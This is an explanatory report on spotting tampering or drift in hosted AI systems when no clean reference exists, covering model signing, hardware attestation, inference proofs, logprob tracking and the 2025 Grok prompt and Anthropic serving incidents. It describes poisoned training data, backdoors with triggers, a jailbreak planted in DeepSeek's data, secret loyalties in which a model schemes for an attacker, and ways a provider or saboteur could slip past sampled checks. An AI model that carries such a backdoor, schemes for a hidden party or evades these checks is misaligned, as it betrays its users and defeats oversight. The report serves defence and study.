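# Detecting tampering or drift in deployed AI systems without a verified clean reference state

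## What is a reference state, and how can it be missing or wrong?

Operators of AI systems, and the people who rely on them, often need to know whether a system is still the one they tested. They usually record the files or behaviour of a version they trust, measure the running version the same way later, and treat a difference as a sign that something has happened to it. This comparison is unreliable if nobody kept an earlier version, if nobody can vouch for the copy that exists, or if an attacker had already altered the system when the measurements began. What an investigator can still find out in those cases depends on which part of the system may have changed and on exactly what someone claims about it.

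A system's *reference state* is the version to which its present version is compared. It is a *verified reference* only if independent evidence shows that it was free of tampering. The *baseline* is the set of measurements taken from the reference state, such as test scores, sampled outputs or activations (the numbers inside a neural network while it processes an input). A baseline can outlast its reference state, for example when a company deletes an old model but keeps its test scores. A baseline can also accurately record a version that someone had already corrupted.

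*Tampering* is a deliberate, unauthorised change to a model, its data, its instructions or the software that runs it. *Drift* is a change over time in a system's inputs, outputs or accuracy that may be unintentional. The two differ in intention, which measurements of outputs do not reveal. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) do not try to distinguish between sources of change, because any systematic difference can break an application or spoil a research result.

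### The parts that can change

Most of the systems this report covers run on a large language model (LLM), a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its *weights* are the numbers it learned in training. A developer can alter them by fine-tuning (further training on new examples) or pruning (removing some of the weights). Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision, which makes the model cheaper to run and slightly different.

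A deployed AI system includes much more than its weights. The *system prompt* is the set of standing instructions that the operator places before each user's message. The serving software routes requests to machines, computes the probability of each possible next token, and picks one. The result can depend on the chips and on the compiler that prepared the code for them. Many systems also fetch documents or web pages before they answer, call tools such as a search engine, and keep a memory of earlier sessions.

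A change in any one of these can alter the answers while the rest stay fixed. In July 2025, xAI found that when a user asked its new model Grok 4 for its surname, the model searched the web and returned a viral meme in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". The developer and blogger Simon Willison recorded the company's explanation and its fix, which was to edit the prompt. New content on the web had caused the fault without any change to the weights or the prompt.

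Most users see none of these parts. They see only what the system returns through an *endpoint*, which is one model that one provider offers through a programming interface (API).

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who calls a system "intact" may mean that it has not changed since some date, that it is the system it is labelled as, or that it has no hidden behaviour. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another.

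A provider might advertise a well-known model but serve a quantized copy from the first day to save money. A monitor that starts on the second day will correctly report no change, even though customers are not getting the named release. Similarly, if a developer trains a model on data that an attacker has poisoned, every copy will carry the attacker's *backdoor*, even if it matches the official release bit for bit for years. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input meets a condition, called the trigger. Conversely, a provider that patches a safety fault has changed its model without necessarily hiding anything in it.

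*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a poisoned release. Chinese operatives fill public code repositories with material designed to pass an American company's data filters. The company trains on it and ships a coding agent that writes exploitable bugs only when it sees signs of American software. The problem goes undetected for nine months. Comparing a deployed copy with the official version would not have revealed it, because the official version was itself compromised. The report also describes a smaller, real case from 2025, in which a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator planted text in public repositories that entered the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, after which users could bypass the model's safety guardrails.

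The same report divides attacks on integrity by the attacker's goal. In *model sabotage*, the attacker makes the model less capable or more expensive to run. In *model subversion*, the attacker plants behaviour that serves their own ends. Subversion ranges from a general political slant, through backdoors with a trigger phrase, to what the report calls sophisticated secret loyalties, where a model would scheme for the attacker in many kinds of situations without needing a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne think basic backdoors are already feasible and secret loyalties may become feasible in the near future.

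They judge sabotage relatively straightforward to detect through performance monitoring and capability benchmarks, and they say much the same of political slant, which standard evaluations should pick up, because both show in ordinary use. A trigger-based backdoor may not show in ordinary use. If the trigger never occurs in the test questions, the compromised model can score exactly as the clean one would, so a baseline of benchmark scores helps detect sabotage but hardly helps detect backdoors.

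### Four ways to lack a good reference

In the simplest case, nobody kept a reference. A customer who begins to suspect an endpoint in September but recorded nothing in July can only compare its behavior with memory. Outsiders are often in this position with system prompts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud published no system prompts for their frontier systems, so outsiders have no official earlier text to compare with a later one.

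In other cases a reference exists but its history is unknown. An engineer may find last year's weights on a backup drive, or download a copy that a stranger uploaded. A file hash (a short code computed from a file's contents) can show that the running weights match that copy, but not whether the copy was clean, because a match doesn't supply the copy's *provenance*, the record of where the model came from and what people did to it.

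A baseline may also date from after the compromise. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's parameters at a later check, θ₁, equal its parameters when monitoring began, θ₀. The test does not require θ₀ to be clean. If an attacker installs a backdoor on Monday and monitoring begins on Tuesday, "no change" is the correct result for as long as the backdoor stays in place, and removing it may well trigger an alarm.

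Finally, the operator may intend the system to keep changing. An assistant with a memory changes after every conversation, and most providers revise their models and prompts. Comparing such a system with last month's version will nearly always show a difference, so the operator needs to know whether someone authorised it. A record of approved changes is more useful for this than a frozen copy.

These situations can overlap. A company may inherit a fine-tuned model of uncertain origin, start measuring it only after a suspicious incident, and keep updating it throughout.

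### Two kinds of error

Even with a sound reference, a monitor makes mistakes, because an unchanged system does not always return the same output. Providers usually sample tokens at random, and the token probabilities can shift slightly depending on which other requests the server is processing. A monitor therefore reduces its measurements to a score, such as the distance between current outputs and the baseline, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of tests on an unchanged system that raise an alarm, and the *missed-detection rate* is the share of tests on a changed system that do not.

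Suppose an engineer runs four tests on a system she knows is unchanged and gets scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6. She then alters a copy, runs four tests on it, and gets 4, 5, 7 and 8. If the monitor raises an alarm for scores above a threshold of 4.5, it raises one false alarm on the unchanged system (the 6) and misses one test on the altered copy (the 4), so both error rates are 25%. Raising the threshold to 6.5 eliminates the false alarms, but the monitor then misses half of the tests on the altered copy.

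The ROC curve plots the share of changes detected against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, and the *ROC AUC* is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen test on the changed system scores higher than a randomly chosen test on the unchanged one, with ties counting half. The engineer's scores make 16 pairs, and the altered copy scores higher in 14 of them, so the AUC is 14/16, or 0.875. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means some threshold separates the two groups perfectly.

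An AUC does not specify a threshold, and the threshold matters a great deal in continuous monitoring. A test that runs every hour with a 1% false-alarm rate will produce about 88 false alarms a year on a system that never changes.

Estimating a detector's error rates requires examples of both unaltered and altered systems. In their 2025 experiments, Chauvin and colleagues took five models with downloadable weights and made 290 altered variants. They ran 1,000 tests of each original against itself and 1,000 of each variant against its original. An operator without a trustworthy original can only compare the running system with itself, which shows how much its scores vary as long as the system doesn't change during the comparison. But if someone had already tampered with the system, the scores show only how much the tampered version varies, and the operator has to guess what the tampering did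 to estimate the missed-detection rate.

### Grok's system prompt, 2025

Grok is xAI's chatbot. It also answers posts on the social network X through the account @grok. Three times in 2025, the version on X ran with instructions that xAI said it should not have had.

In February somebody added a line to Grok's prompt telling it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation, thinking it would help, as Nolan reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee* (2025). The change counts as tampering because it was unauthorised, even if the employee meant well. Nolan describes the effect as brief but gives no exact duration. Users found the line because xAI left the prompt open to inspection, and Babuschkin said that the company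 reverted it as soon as they pointed it out. The line was so plainly objectionable that users did not need an earlier version for comparison, but a subtler edit would have been much harder to spot without one.

The change in May was less visible. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt of the bot on X so that it gave a set response on a political topic, and users who asked about unrelated matters got remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said in a statement, printed in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, that the change was unauthorised and had circumvented its code review. According to heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt*, users noticed the fault, it lasted a few hours, and xAI did not explain how the change had at first escaped attention. Outsiders could compare the replies only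 with the bot's usual behaviour, which was enough because the replies were so strange. Since xAI reviews prompt changes, it presumably also had the last approved text, and checking the live prompt against that text would have caught the edit within minutes. xAI mentioned no such check in its statement. It promised a round-the-clock monitoring team and began publishing its prompts on GitHub.

So when the bot began posting antisemitic remarks in July, a public reference existed, but it misled the people who used it. On 10 July, Willison gave his best guess at the cause, pointing to lines in the published prompt that included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if Grok could substantiate them. The day before, Musk had instead blamed the bot for being "too compliant to user prompts", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*.

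The company's own investigation, reproduced on the Dutch-language page *Groks instructies*, instead found that an update to code upstream of the bot had appended a block of old instructions to the prompt. The update went live at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, and the language model had not changed. Staff saw undesired responses the next morning and disabled the bot at about 3:13 that afternoon, some 16 hours after the update. They then experimented with removing and varying parts of the instructions, and traced the behaviour to three lines that told Grok not to be afraid to offend the politically correct, to match the tone of a post, and to reply as a human would. On this account nobody intended the result, so it counts as drift under the definition above, even though it was abrupt.

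Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noticed that the politically-correct line appeared nowhere in the history of the published prompts. An outsider who checked the repository every hour would have found nothing wrong, because the repository was separate from the running system and xAI synchronized the two by hand. Willison urged xAI to make the repository update automatically whenever a new prompt went live. By November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, the repository held prompts for Grok 3, Grok 4 and the bot on X, as well as the text that xAI adds before API requests. However, publishing a prompt does not prove that the servers use it.

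### Anthropic's infrastructure faults, 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the company's serving infrastructure that degraded the answers of its Claude models between early August and September. The company took weeks to find the faults, even though it had all the references it needed.

The most widely quoted figure comes from a routing fault. From 5 August, some requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August a routine change in load balancing (the distribution of traffic among servers) raised the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished rolling it out on its own platform by 16 September.

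On 25 August a misconfiguration on Google's TPU chips caused Claude to occasionally insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious syntax errors into code. Anthropic rolled that back on 2 September. At almost the same time (the postmortem gives both 25 and 26 August), new code for choosing tokens exposed a latent bug in the TPU compiler that sometimes excluded the most probable token from consideration. A workaround from December 2024 had been masking this bug, but engineers had removed it because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem. They rolled the new code back for Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September.

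Users began reporting worse answers in early August, before Anthropic's tests had detected a problem. Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual complaints, and it opened an investigation only towards the end of the month. It had the earlier software, benchmarks and safety evaluations, and it released changes to a small group first. The evaluations still missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and Anthropic concedes that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the conversations in which things had gone wrong. The compiler bug was erratic, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and switching on debugging tools could change the outcome.

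Chauvin and colleagues (2026) cite the episode as one that went undetected for weeks despite affecting 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at peak. That is accurate, but the known share was around 0.8% for more than three weeks and peaked only days before the fix. The low share partly explains the delay. If a monitor sends 100 requests and each has an independent 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, there is a 45% chance that none of them does. At 16%, the monitor would be practically certain to hit the fault, though it would still have to recognise that the answer was degraded.

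Customers could make one comparison without relying on old records. The character fault did not affect Claude on Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, so in the last days of August anyone could compare a faulty version with a working one by sending the same prompts to Anthropic's own API and to one of those platforms. A hash of the weights would not have revealed any of the three faults, because none of them was in the weights. The episode also makes Banerjee and Aarne's view of sabotage look somewhat optimistic. Nobody was trying to hide these faults, and they lowered the model's quality in a way that benchmarks should detect, yet a well-equipped developer's benchmarks did not detect them. A saboteur who kept the damage to 1% of requests could expect to evade detection at least as well.

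## What can hashes, signatures and hardware attestation establish?

When a training run ends, the developer has several large weight files, a configuration file, a tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and often a prompt template. People then copy, convert, upload, download and load these files before the model is deployed, and somebody could change them at each handover. Cryptographic checks detect such changes very reliably. But every check compares the files with an expected value, so its usefulness depends on who supplied that value and when.

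### Signing a release

The developer starts by hashing each file, usually with SHA-256, which reduces a file of any size to 256 bits. Changing one bit of the file gives an unrelated hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. However, matching the expected hash means little if that hash came from the download page, because an attacker who replaced the file could have replaced the hash too.

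A digital signature ties the expected values to the signer's identity. The main scheme for models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. The signing program lists every file in the release with its hash in a manifest, which the publisher signs with a private key. The recipient checks the signature with the matching public key, rehashes the files on disk and compares the results with the manifest. Any mismatch makes the check fail, according to *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry's Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI).

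The recipient also has to decide beforehand whose signature to accept, because an attacker can make a valid signature with their own key. IBM tells users of its Granite models to specify both the expected signer (an IBM email address) and the IBM service that confirmed that identity. The signer need not be the developer. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* gives the example of a catalogue page for Meta's Llama 3.1, where NVIDIA vouches for the files as it published them. NVIDIA instructs users to download the certificate from the same catalogue service as the model, so anyone who downloads it again each time still depends on the security of that service.

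A signature covers only the files in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) examined the common practice of signing only the weights or the packaged program, which lets an attacker edit prompt templates and configuration files without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole release, as OMS allows, covers those files too.

CoSAI recommends signing a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and its publication. NVIDIA signs just before publishing. A developer who signs at both points can compare the two manifests, and an unexplained difference narrows the search for tampering to the time between the two signings.

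### The public log, and how many publishers sign

Signing keys can leak, and anyone who obtains one can then sign anything. Sigstore, a set of signing tools that OMS supports, replaces the long-lived key with a certificate that expires quickly and names the account the signer logged in with. It also records each signature in a public log called Rekor. A recipient can compare a signature with its log entry, and a publisher can search the log for unauthorised signatures in its name.

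When the signing library reached version 1.0 in 2025, Google argued that the log rules out "split-view" attacks, in which different users receive different models under one name. That seems slightly too strong, because a publisher could sign and log two versions, and somebody would still have to notice the second entry. The log can also help an operator who kept no records, since an old entry can confirm that the publisher signed a copy found on a backup drive. The operator must still have the copy, because the log stores signatures and hashes, not models.

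Adoption of model signing is patchy. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. IBM signs its Granite models but calls the feature experimental, and Red Hat's *Model Transparency* offers the signing tool as a technology preview. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Google automatically signed models on upload to Kaggle, a site for sharing models and datasets. Those signatures tied each model to the uploader's account, which is weaker evidence than a signature from the training run.

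*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) counted 2,942,466 public models in its snapshot of Hugging Face, the largest open model hub. Their model cards, the documents that describe each model, supplied on average less than a fifth of the information the study looked for. There appears to be no published count of how many of these models are signed.

People may not run the model that was signed. Many users download a quantized copy that a third party made from the signed weights, and its bytes differ from the original's. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 popular repositories of such copies and found that none recorded enough about the conversion for an outsider to repeat it. The third party can sign the copy, but that signature shows only who made it.

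### Checking at load

A signature helps only if it is checked. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines KServe, widely used open-source software for running models on clusters of servers. In KServe's usual configuration, a new server downloads the model weights as it starts, after the cluster's security checks have finished, and does not check them against anything. Kliukovkin proposed adding this check to the component that downloads the weights. The proposal was still under review in July 2026.

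Operators can check a model in two ways. They can pin a digest by recording the exact hash they expect and vouching for it themselves, or they can require a signature and rely on the publisher to vouch for the model. A signature check alone would accept anything the publisher ever signed, so an attacker who controlled the storage could substitute an older release with a known flaw. The operator therefore needs to specify the model and version too. The server must also refuse to start if the signature is missing, since the same attacker could delete it.

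Hashing adds very little time if the server does it during the download. For a 140 GB model (about 70 billion parameters at 16 bits each), Kliukovkin measured a 37-minute download, and hashing added less than 0.1% to that time. Hashing the files in a second pass added 53%, or about 20 minutes. However, the check happens only once, so another program that shares the server's storage could alter the files afterwards. If only the model server restarts, it reads them again without a new check.

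### Attesting to the software

File checks don't cover the serving software, which *Anthropic's postmortem* showed can degrade a model's answers even when its weights are unchanged. Attestation extends the comparison to that software. An attestation is a statement, signed by hardware, about the software and data it has loaded. It usually comes from a *trusted execution environment* (TEE), a protected area of a processor that the machine's operator cannot inspect or alter from outside. The hardware hashes the software as it loads and signs the resulting value, called a measurement, with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified. A remote verifier then receives the measurement and signature.

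The Weight Custody Manifest, a standard that the company OPAQUE released in September 2026, uses this to protect model builders. A builder ships encrypted weights to a customer's servers and wants only approved software to decrypt them. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) sets out the exchange:

1. The customer's server asks a key broker for a single-use challenge, so that nobody can replay old evidence.
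2. The CPU, and where necessary the GPU, return signed evidence that binds the challenge to a measurement of the running software and to a key for that launch.
3. The broker checks the certificates, the signatures and the freshness of the evidence, and whether the manufacturer has revoked anything.
4. If the evidence meets the conditions that the builder signed, the broker releases the decryption key. Otherwise it withholds the key.

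The chip maker vouches for the evidence here, and the builder vouches for the expected measurement. A customer could use the same kind of evidence to check a provider, but would need an expected measurement that did not come from the provider alone. The measured software would also have to hash the weights and the system prompt as it loaded them, or the attestation would not cover them. Each legitimate update changes the measurement, so somebody has to approve the new value. AAIF's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by an OPAQUE executive, lists software updates among the things a release policy has to accommodate.

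Attestation fails if an attacker extracts the signing key from the chip, because the verifier cannot tell the attacker's signatures from the chip's. Help Net Security notes that researchers have documented physical attacks on such hardware. It also found that the standard's public test suite uses synthetic evidence and skips the GPU's cryptographic checks. However, OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers.

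Approved software can also be faulty. In August 2025, Anthropic itself deployed the code that exposed the compiler bug, so an attestation of that code would have matched the approved value.

### A backdoored release that passes every check

Suppose a software company trains a customer-service model on web text that includes an attacker's poisoned examples. The finished model has a backdoor that nobody at the company knows about. If a message contains a certain odd phrase, the model discloses other customers' details.

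On Monday the company hashes the release's 12 files and signs the manifest, and Sigstore logs the signature. On Thursday a bank downloads the model. All 12 hashes match, the company's signature is valid and appears in the log, and the version is the latest. The bank's server checks the hashes again at load, and the chips then attest that the serving software's measurement matches the approved one. On Friday someone sends the odd phrase, and the model discloses the details.

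None of the checks malfunctioned. The bank has excellent evidence that the files are the company's release and have not changed since Monday, but the model already had the backdoor when the company hashed it. Google says users can trust a signed model as long as nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. Nobody did in this example, so the condition needs to include the training data as well. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that the integrity of any trained model depends on that data. Liu and Tsai list "nothing" as what a verifier gains from repeating the conversion when the weights were malicious from the start.

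Once somebody discovers the backdoor, the bank can use the signed records to tell immediately whether its copy belongs to the affected release. If the company also signed a record of how it made the model, which CoSAI calls a provenance claim, investigators can use it to look for the poisoned dataset and for other models trained on that dataset.

### What a hash taken today still gives

Many operators have no earlier record to check their model files against. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that enterprises rarely track how they alter the models they download. They can still hash the files now. As Nesbitt (2026) says of ordinary software packages in *Signing is for the bad days*, this cannot show whether the bytes were ever right, but it makes any later tampering detectable, provided the hash is kept where an intruder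 on the server cannot edit it.

The operator can also use today's hash to learn about the past if somebody else recorded one earlier. A match with the publisher's manifest shows that the files are the signed release. A match with a deployment log from March shows that the files are the same as those in use in March, which may already have been altered. Without an earlier record, the operator can compare servers with one another. If 11 of 12 servers hold identical files and the twelfth differs, the files in one group or the other have changed, and the larger group is not necessarily the clean one. If all 12 match, an attacker may still have altered the files before the operator copied them to the servers.

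Keeping the files as well as the hash is worthwhile. The hash is enough to identify a release that the publisher later withdraws, but an investigator needs the weights to run a new test for backdoors.

### Changes in memory after loading

Checks on the weight file, such as hashes, do not detect bits that change in the copy the server loads into GPU memory, which may stay there for weeks. Some of these changes are accidental hardware faults, but an attacker can also cause them by running a program on the same GPU that disturbs neighbouring memory cells. In *GPUHammer* (2025), Lin, Qu and Saileshwar demonstrated this on an NVIDIA A6000 and found that flipping a single bit could reduce an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to under 1%.

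Error-correcting memory is the usual defence. The hardware stores extra bits with each block of data, which let it repair one flipped bit and detect two. The Toronto researchers reported that on the A6000 this slows inference by up to 10% and reduces usable memory by about 6%. But the hardware computes the extra bits from whatever a program writes, so it cannot detect malicious software that overwrites the weights through ordinary writes.

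Rehashing the weights in memory can detect changes made after loading. The result often won't match the file's hash, because serving software may rearrange or convert the weights as it loads them, so the operator instead compares it with a hash taken immediately after a verified load. Constantly rehashing the whole model would slow the server, so the operator might check a random sample of blocks. If the checker picks a new random 1% of the blocks each minute, it has a 50% chance of finding a single corrupted block within 69 minutes and a 95% chance within about five hours.

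Other run-time checks do not need to read the weights. In *Michscan*, Paul and Zuzak measured the power that a microcontroller drew while running small neural networks, and used a statistical test to compare the readings with a template from the unaltered model. Individual readings were too noisy to tell a clean model from a poisoned one by eye, but the test detected every alteration from five inferences, with no false alarms, across 1,600 test cases. However, the user has to make the template in a trusted setting before deployment, so the method needs a verified reference. Cloud customers cannot currently use it, because they have no access to power readings from the provider's machines.

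### Proving which model produced an answer

A customer who uses a model through an endpoint has no files to hash and no server to inspect. The provider may serve a different model from the advertised one to save money or to manage load. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) notes that a busy service may send requests to whichever variant has spare capacity. If the provider does not cooperate, the customer has to rely on statistical tests of the answers. A cooperative provider can publish a *commitment* to its weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them, and then show that particular answers came from those weights.

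With trusted hardware, the attested software hashes the weights and signs each answer with a key that the attestation ties to that launch. Nobody recomputes the answer, so small numerical differences between machines do not matter. Cai and colleagues consider the performance overhead lower than that of cryptographic proofs, but the provider has to run suitable hardware, and the customer has to trust its manufacturer.

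A *zero-knowledge proof* removes the need to trust the chip. The provider expresses the model's calculation as a very large system of equations, then proves that it knows weights that satisfy the equations and match the commitment. The customer can check the proof without seeing the weights or running the model. However, generating the proof is slow. zkLLM, which Sun, Li and Zhang published in 2024, took just under 15 minutes to prove one inference of a model with 13 billion parameters, though the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes.

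The equations have to cover more than the weights. In *Sable* (2026), the provider proves a statement about the weight commitment, the prompt, the answer, a random number from the client and the decoding policy, which sets the sampling temperature, the maximum length and the tokens that end an answer. Without the rule on ending tokens, a provider could save money by cutting any valid answer short, and the shortened answer would also be valid. Because the provider already knows the answer when it makes the proof, it can evaluate all the positions in one pass. A prompt of *P* tokens and an answer of *G* tokens require *P* + *G* − 1 positions, since the last token of the answer is not an input to the model.

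*Sable* requires the answer to match bit for bit, which is possible because its arithmetic always gives the same result. Ordinary GPU arithmetic can give different results because computers round after each addition and different chips add numbers in different orders. With three significant digits, for example, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again, but adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Two servers that haven't been tampered with can therefore give slightly different outputs from the same model.

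*Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which covers models from GPT-2 to 70 billion parameters, deals with this by fixing one quantized version of the model that always picks the most probable token. A valid proof shows agreement with that version, but it is not evidence that a normal floating-point run took place or that a 16-bit service would have given the same answer. A customer who paid for the full-precision release would therefore get a proof about a different version. The equations also allow slightly approximate calculations, and the paper does not prove that every calculation within the allowed range produces the same tokens.

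To save work, the method divides the calculation into chunks and proves only a sample of them. If a provider altered one chunk out of 80 and the customer checked 8 at random, the check would miss the alteration 90% of the time. Substituting a different model would alter nearly every chunk, so it would be much harder to hide.

TOPLOC, which researchers at Prime Intellect published in 2025, tolerates small differences instead. It uses *locality-sensitive hashing*, which gives similar codes for similar inputs, whereas SHA-256 gives unrelated ones. The provider encodes the largest activations from the model's last layer in 258 bytes for every 32 tokens of the answer. A verifier with the same weights runs the prompt and answer through the model and checks whether the resulting activations are close enough to the provider's. This takes a single pass, so it is faster than generating the text token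 by token. In the developers' tests, the method detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms across different types of GPU.

Any such tolerance can also let small changes go undetected. Liu and Tsai measured this for stored files rather than activations. They found that differences between untampered conversions could hide random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights, and that a targeted edit evaded their test. TOPLOC also requires the verifier to have the weights and a GPU that can run them. That suits open-weight models, but only the provider or an auditor with access could check a closed model.

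Recent work has tried to reduce the computing time that verification adds for both provider and customer. Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, report that their method added 0.97% to the running time of LLaMA2 for the provider and 0.12% for the customer, who does not have to rerun the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) offers a narrower guarantee. It limits the chance that a provider passes verification after running another model from a specified range of alternatives, but does not cover other ways of cheating.

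All of these methods tie an answer to a commitment, but the customer still needs to know which model the commitment represents. If the provider computed it from a quantized or rearranged copy of the weights, it will not match any hash in the publisher's signed manifest, and someone with access to both versions has to confirm the connection. A customer who cannot get that confirmation can still record the commitment and check monthly whether it has changed. If it hasn't, that is evidence that the weights are the same as before, though not proof of which model they belong to.

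## Can an outsider tell whether a hosted model has changed?

Commitments and proofs of inference need the provider's cooperation. Without it, a customer can only send prompts to the endpoint and examine the answers. Comparing those answers with a reference can reveal many changes, including some very small ones. Usually the only reference available is a set of answers the customer collected earlier from the same endpoint.

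Security engineers call this *trust on first use*. One example is SSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. The first time a user connects to a server, SSH records the server's cryptographic key, and most users accept it without checking that it is genuine. If the key is different next time, SSH displays a warning. This works well unless an impostor intercepted the first connection, in which case SSH accepts the impostor from then on and displays the warning when the user reaches the real server.

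When an outsider monitors an endpoint, the first answers become the baseline, although nobody has verified the model that produced them. Later tests can therefore detect only changes made since those first answers.

### Earlier methods and the references they needed

The first methods for testing a remote model assumed that someone had a clean original. In *TamperNN*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) considered a company that installs an image classifier on its devices and later wants to check it remotely. Tampering with a classifier tends to shift the boundaries between its classes, so images near a boundary are the most likely to change class. The company chooses such images as *markers* and stores the original model's answers before it ships the devices. If a device later gives a different answer for any marker, its model has changed.

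If each marker has an independent probability *p* of changing class, then *s* markers detect the tampering with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*s*. Detecting it 99% of the time takes 7 markers if *p* is 0.5, but about 460 if *p* is 0.01. In the tests on handwritten digits, the best markers changed class up to 86% of the time. Ordinary test images changed class less than 2% of the time, except on a model with a backdoor, where about 5% did. Images of random black and white pixels changed class about 46% of the time on that model. Ten of them would therefore detect the backdoor more than 99% of the time, compared with about 42% for ten ordinary images.

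False alarms were impossible in this setting, because the company knew the original's answers and the classifier always gave the same answer to the same image. Neither condition holds for a customer monitoring a hosted language model. However, the random-pixel method needs only the original's answers, not its weights, so a customer could start using it on a model of unknown history.

In *PublicCheck*, Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues (2022) also began with a clean model but did not trust the provider. The developer gives the model to an independent server, which generates test images and records the correct responses before the provider receives the model. Customers obtain a few of these images and send them to the provider's endpoint. The images resemble normal queries because a provider that recognised a monitoring query could treat it differently. In the experiments, fewer than ten queries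 were enough to detect every alteration.

Customers of commercial services can rarely consult such a server. In *Did the Model Change?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2021) tested speech, sentiment and facial-emotion services in April 2020 and again a year later, using the same labelled datasets. Accuracy had changed by more than one percentage point in 12 of the 36 combinations of service and dataset. IBM's speech service lost about 7 points on a set of spoken digits, partly because it had begun to mistake "four" for "five".

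The reference here was the service as the researchers found it in 2020, but the labels gave them a second standard that did not depend on the provider. A customer can tell that "five" is the wrong transcription of "four" without knowing what the service returned a year earlier. However, accuracy measured against labels can stay the same while the answers change. *HAPI* (2022), a dataset of such services' predictions from 2020 to 2022, includes a Microsoft service that changed 3% of its answers on one set of faces with almost no change in accuracy. Many updates fixed some errors and introduced others.

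Repeating a benchmark is also expensive because language model providers charge by the token. According to Chauvin and colleagues, the DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. More recent methods are designed to get the same information from far fewer tokens.

### Why identical requests give different logprobs

A language model computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software converts these scores into probabilities. If token *i* has logit *z*ᵢ, its probability at temperature *T* is

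P(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the tokens with the highest logits, and a high temperature spreads it out. A *logprob* is the logarithm of a token's probability at a temperature of 1. Some providers return the logprobs of the most probable tokens along with the answer.

The same prompt can produce different logprobs, mainly because servers process requests in batches. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, and it can affect the order in which the GPU adds numbers, and therefore the rounding. Successive requests may also go to different types of GPU. Random sampling can change the words a prompt produces, but it doesn't explain the differences in logprobs, because the software computes them before it picks a token.

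When Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 for two weeks in August 2025, each token's logprob fluctuated around a steady average. An investigator who treated any difference as a change would raise alarms constantly, so the investigator has to compare averages.

### Logprob tracking

Chauvin and colleagues call their method logprob tracking. It compares two periods as follows:

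1. Send the single letter "x", and ask for one token of output with the logprobs of the top tokens. Providers that support this return between 5 and 20.
2. Repeat the request until there are *N* responses from each period.
3. If a token appears in some responses but not in others, fill each gap with the lowest logprob in that response, since the true value cannot be higher.
4. Average each token's logprob within each period.
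5. Take the absolute difference between the two averages for each token, then average these differences over all the tokens.

If āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the averages for token *i* in the two periods, and *m* is the number of different tokens, the result is

*S* = (1/*m*) Σᵢ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

Random variation makes *S* greater than zero even if nothing has changed. A *permutation test* estimates how large *S* would be by chance. It pools the responses from both periods, shuffles them into two random groups of *N*, and recalculates *S*. After many shuffles, the *p-value* is the share of shuffles that gave an *S* at least as large as the real one. If the model hasn't changed, the labels "July" and "September" are arbitrary, so the real *S* should be typical of the shuffled values.

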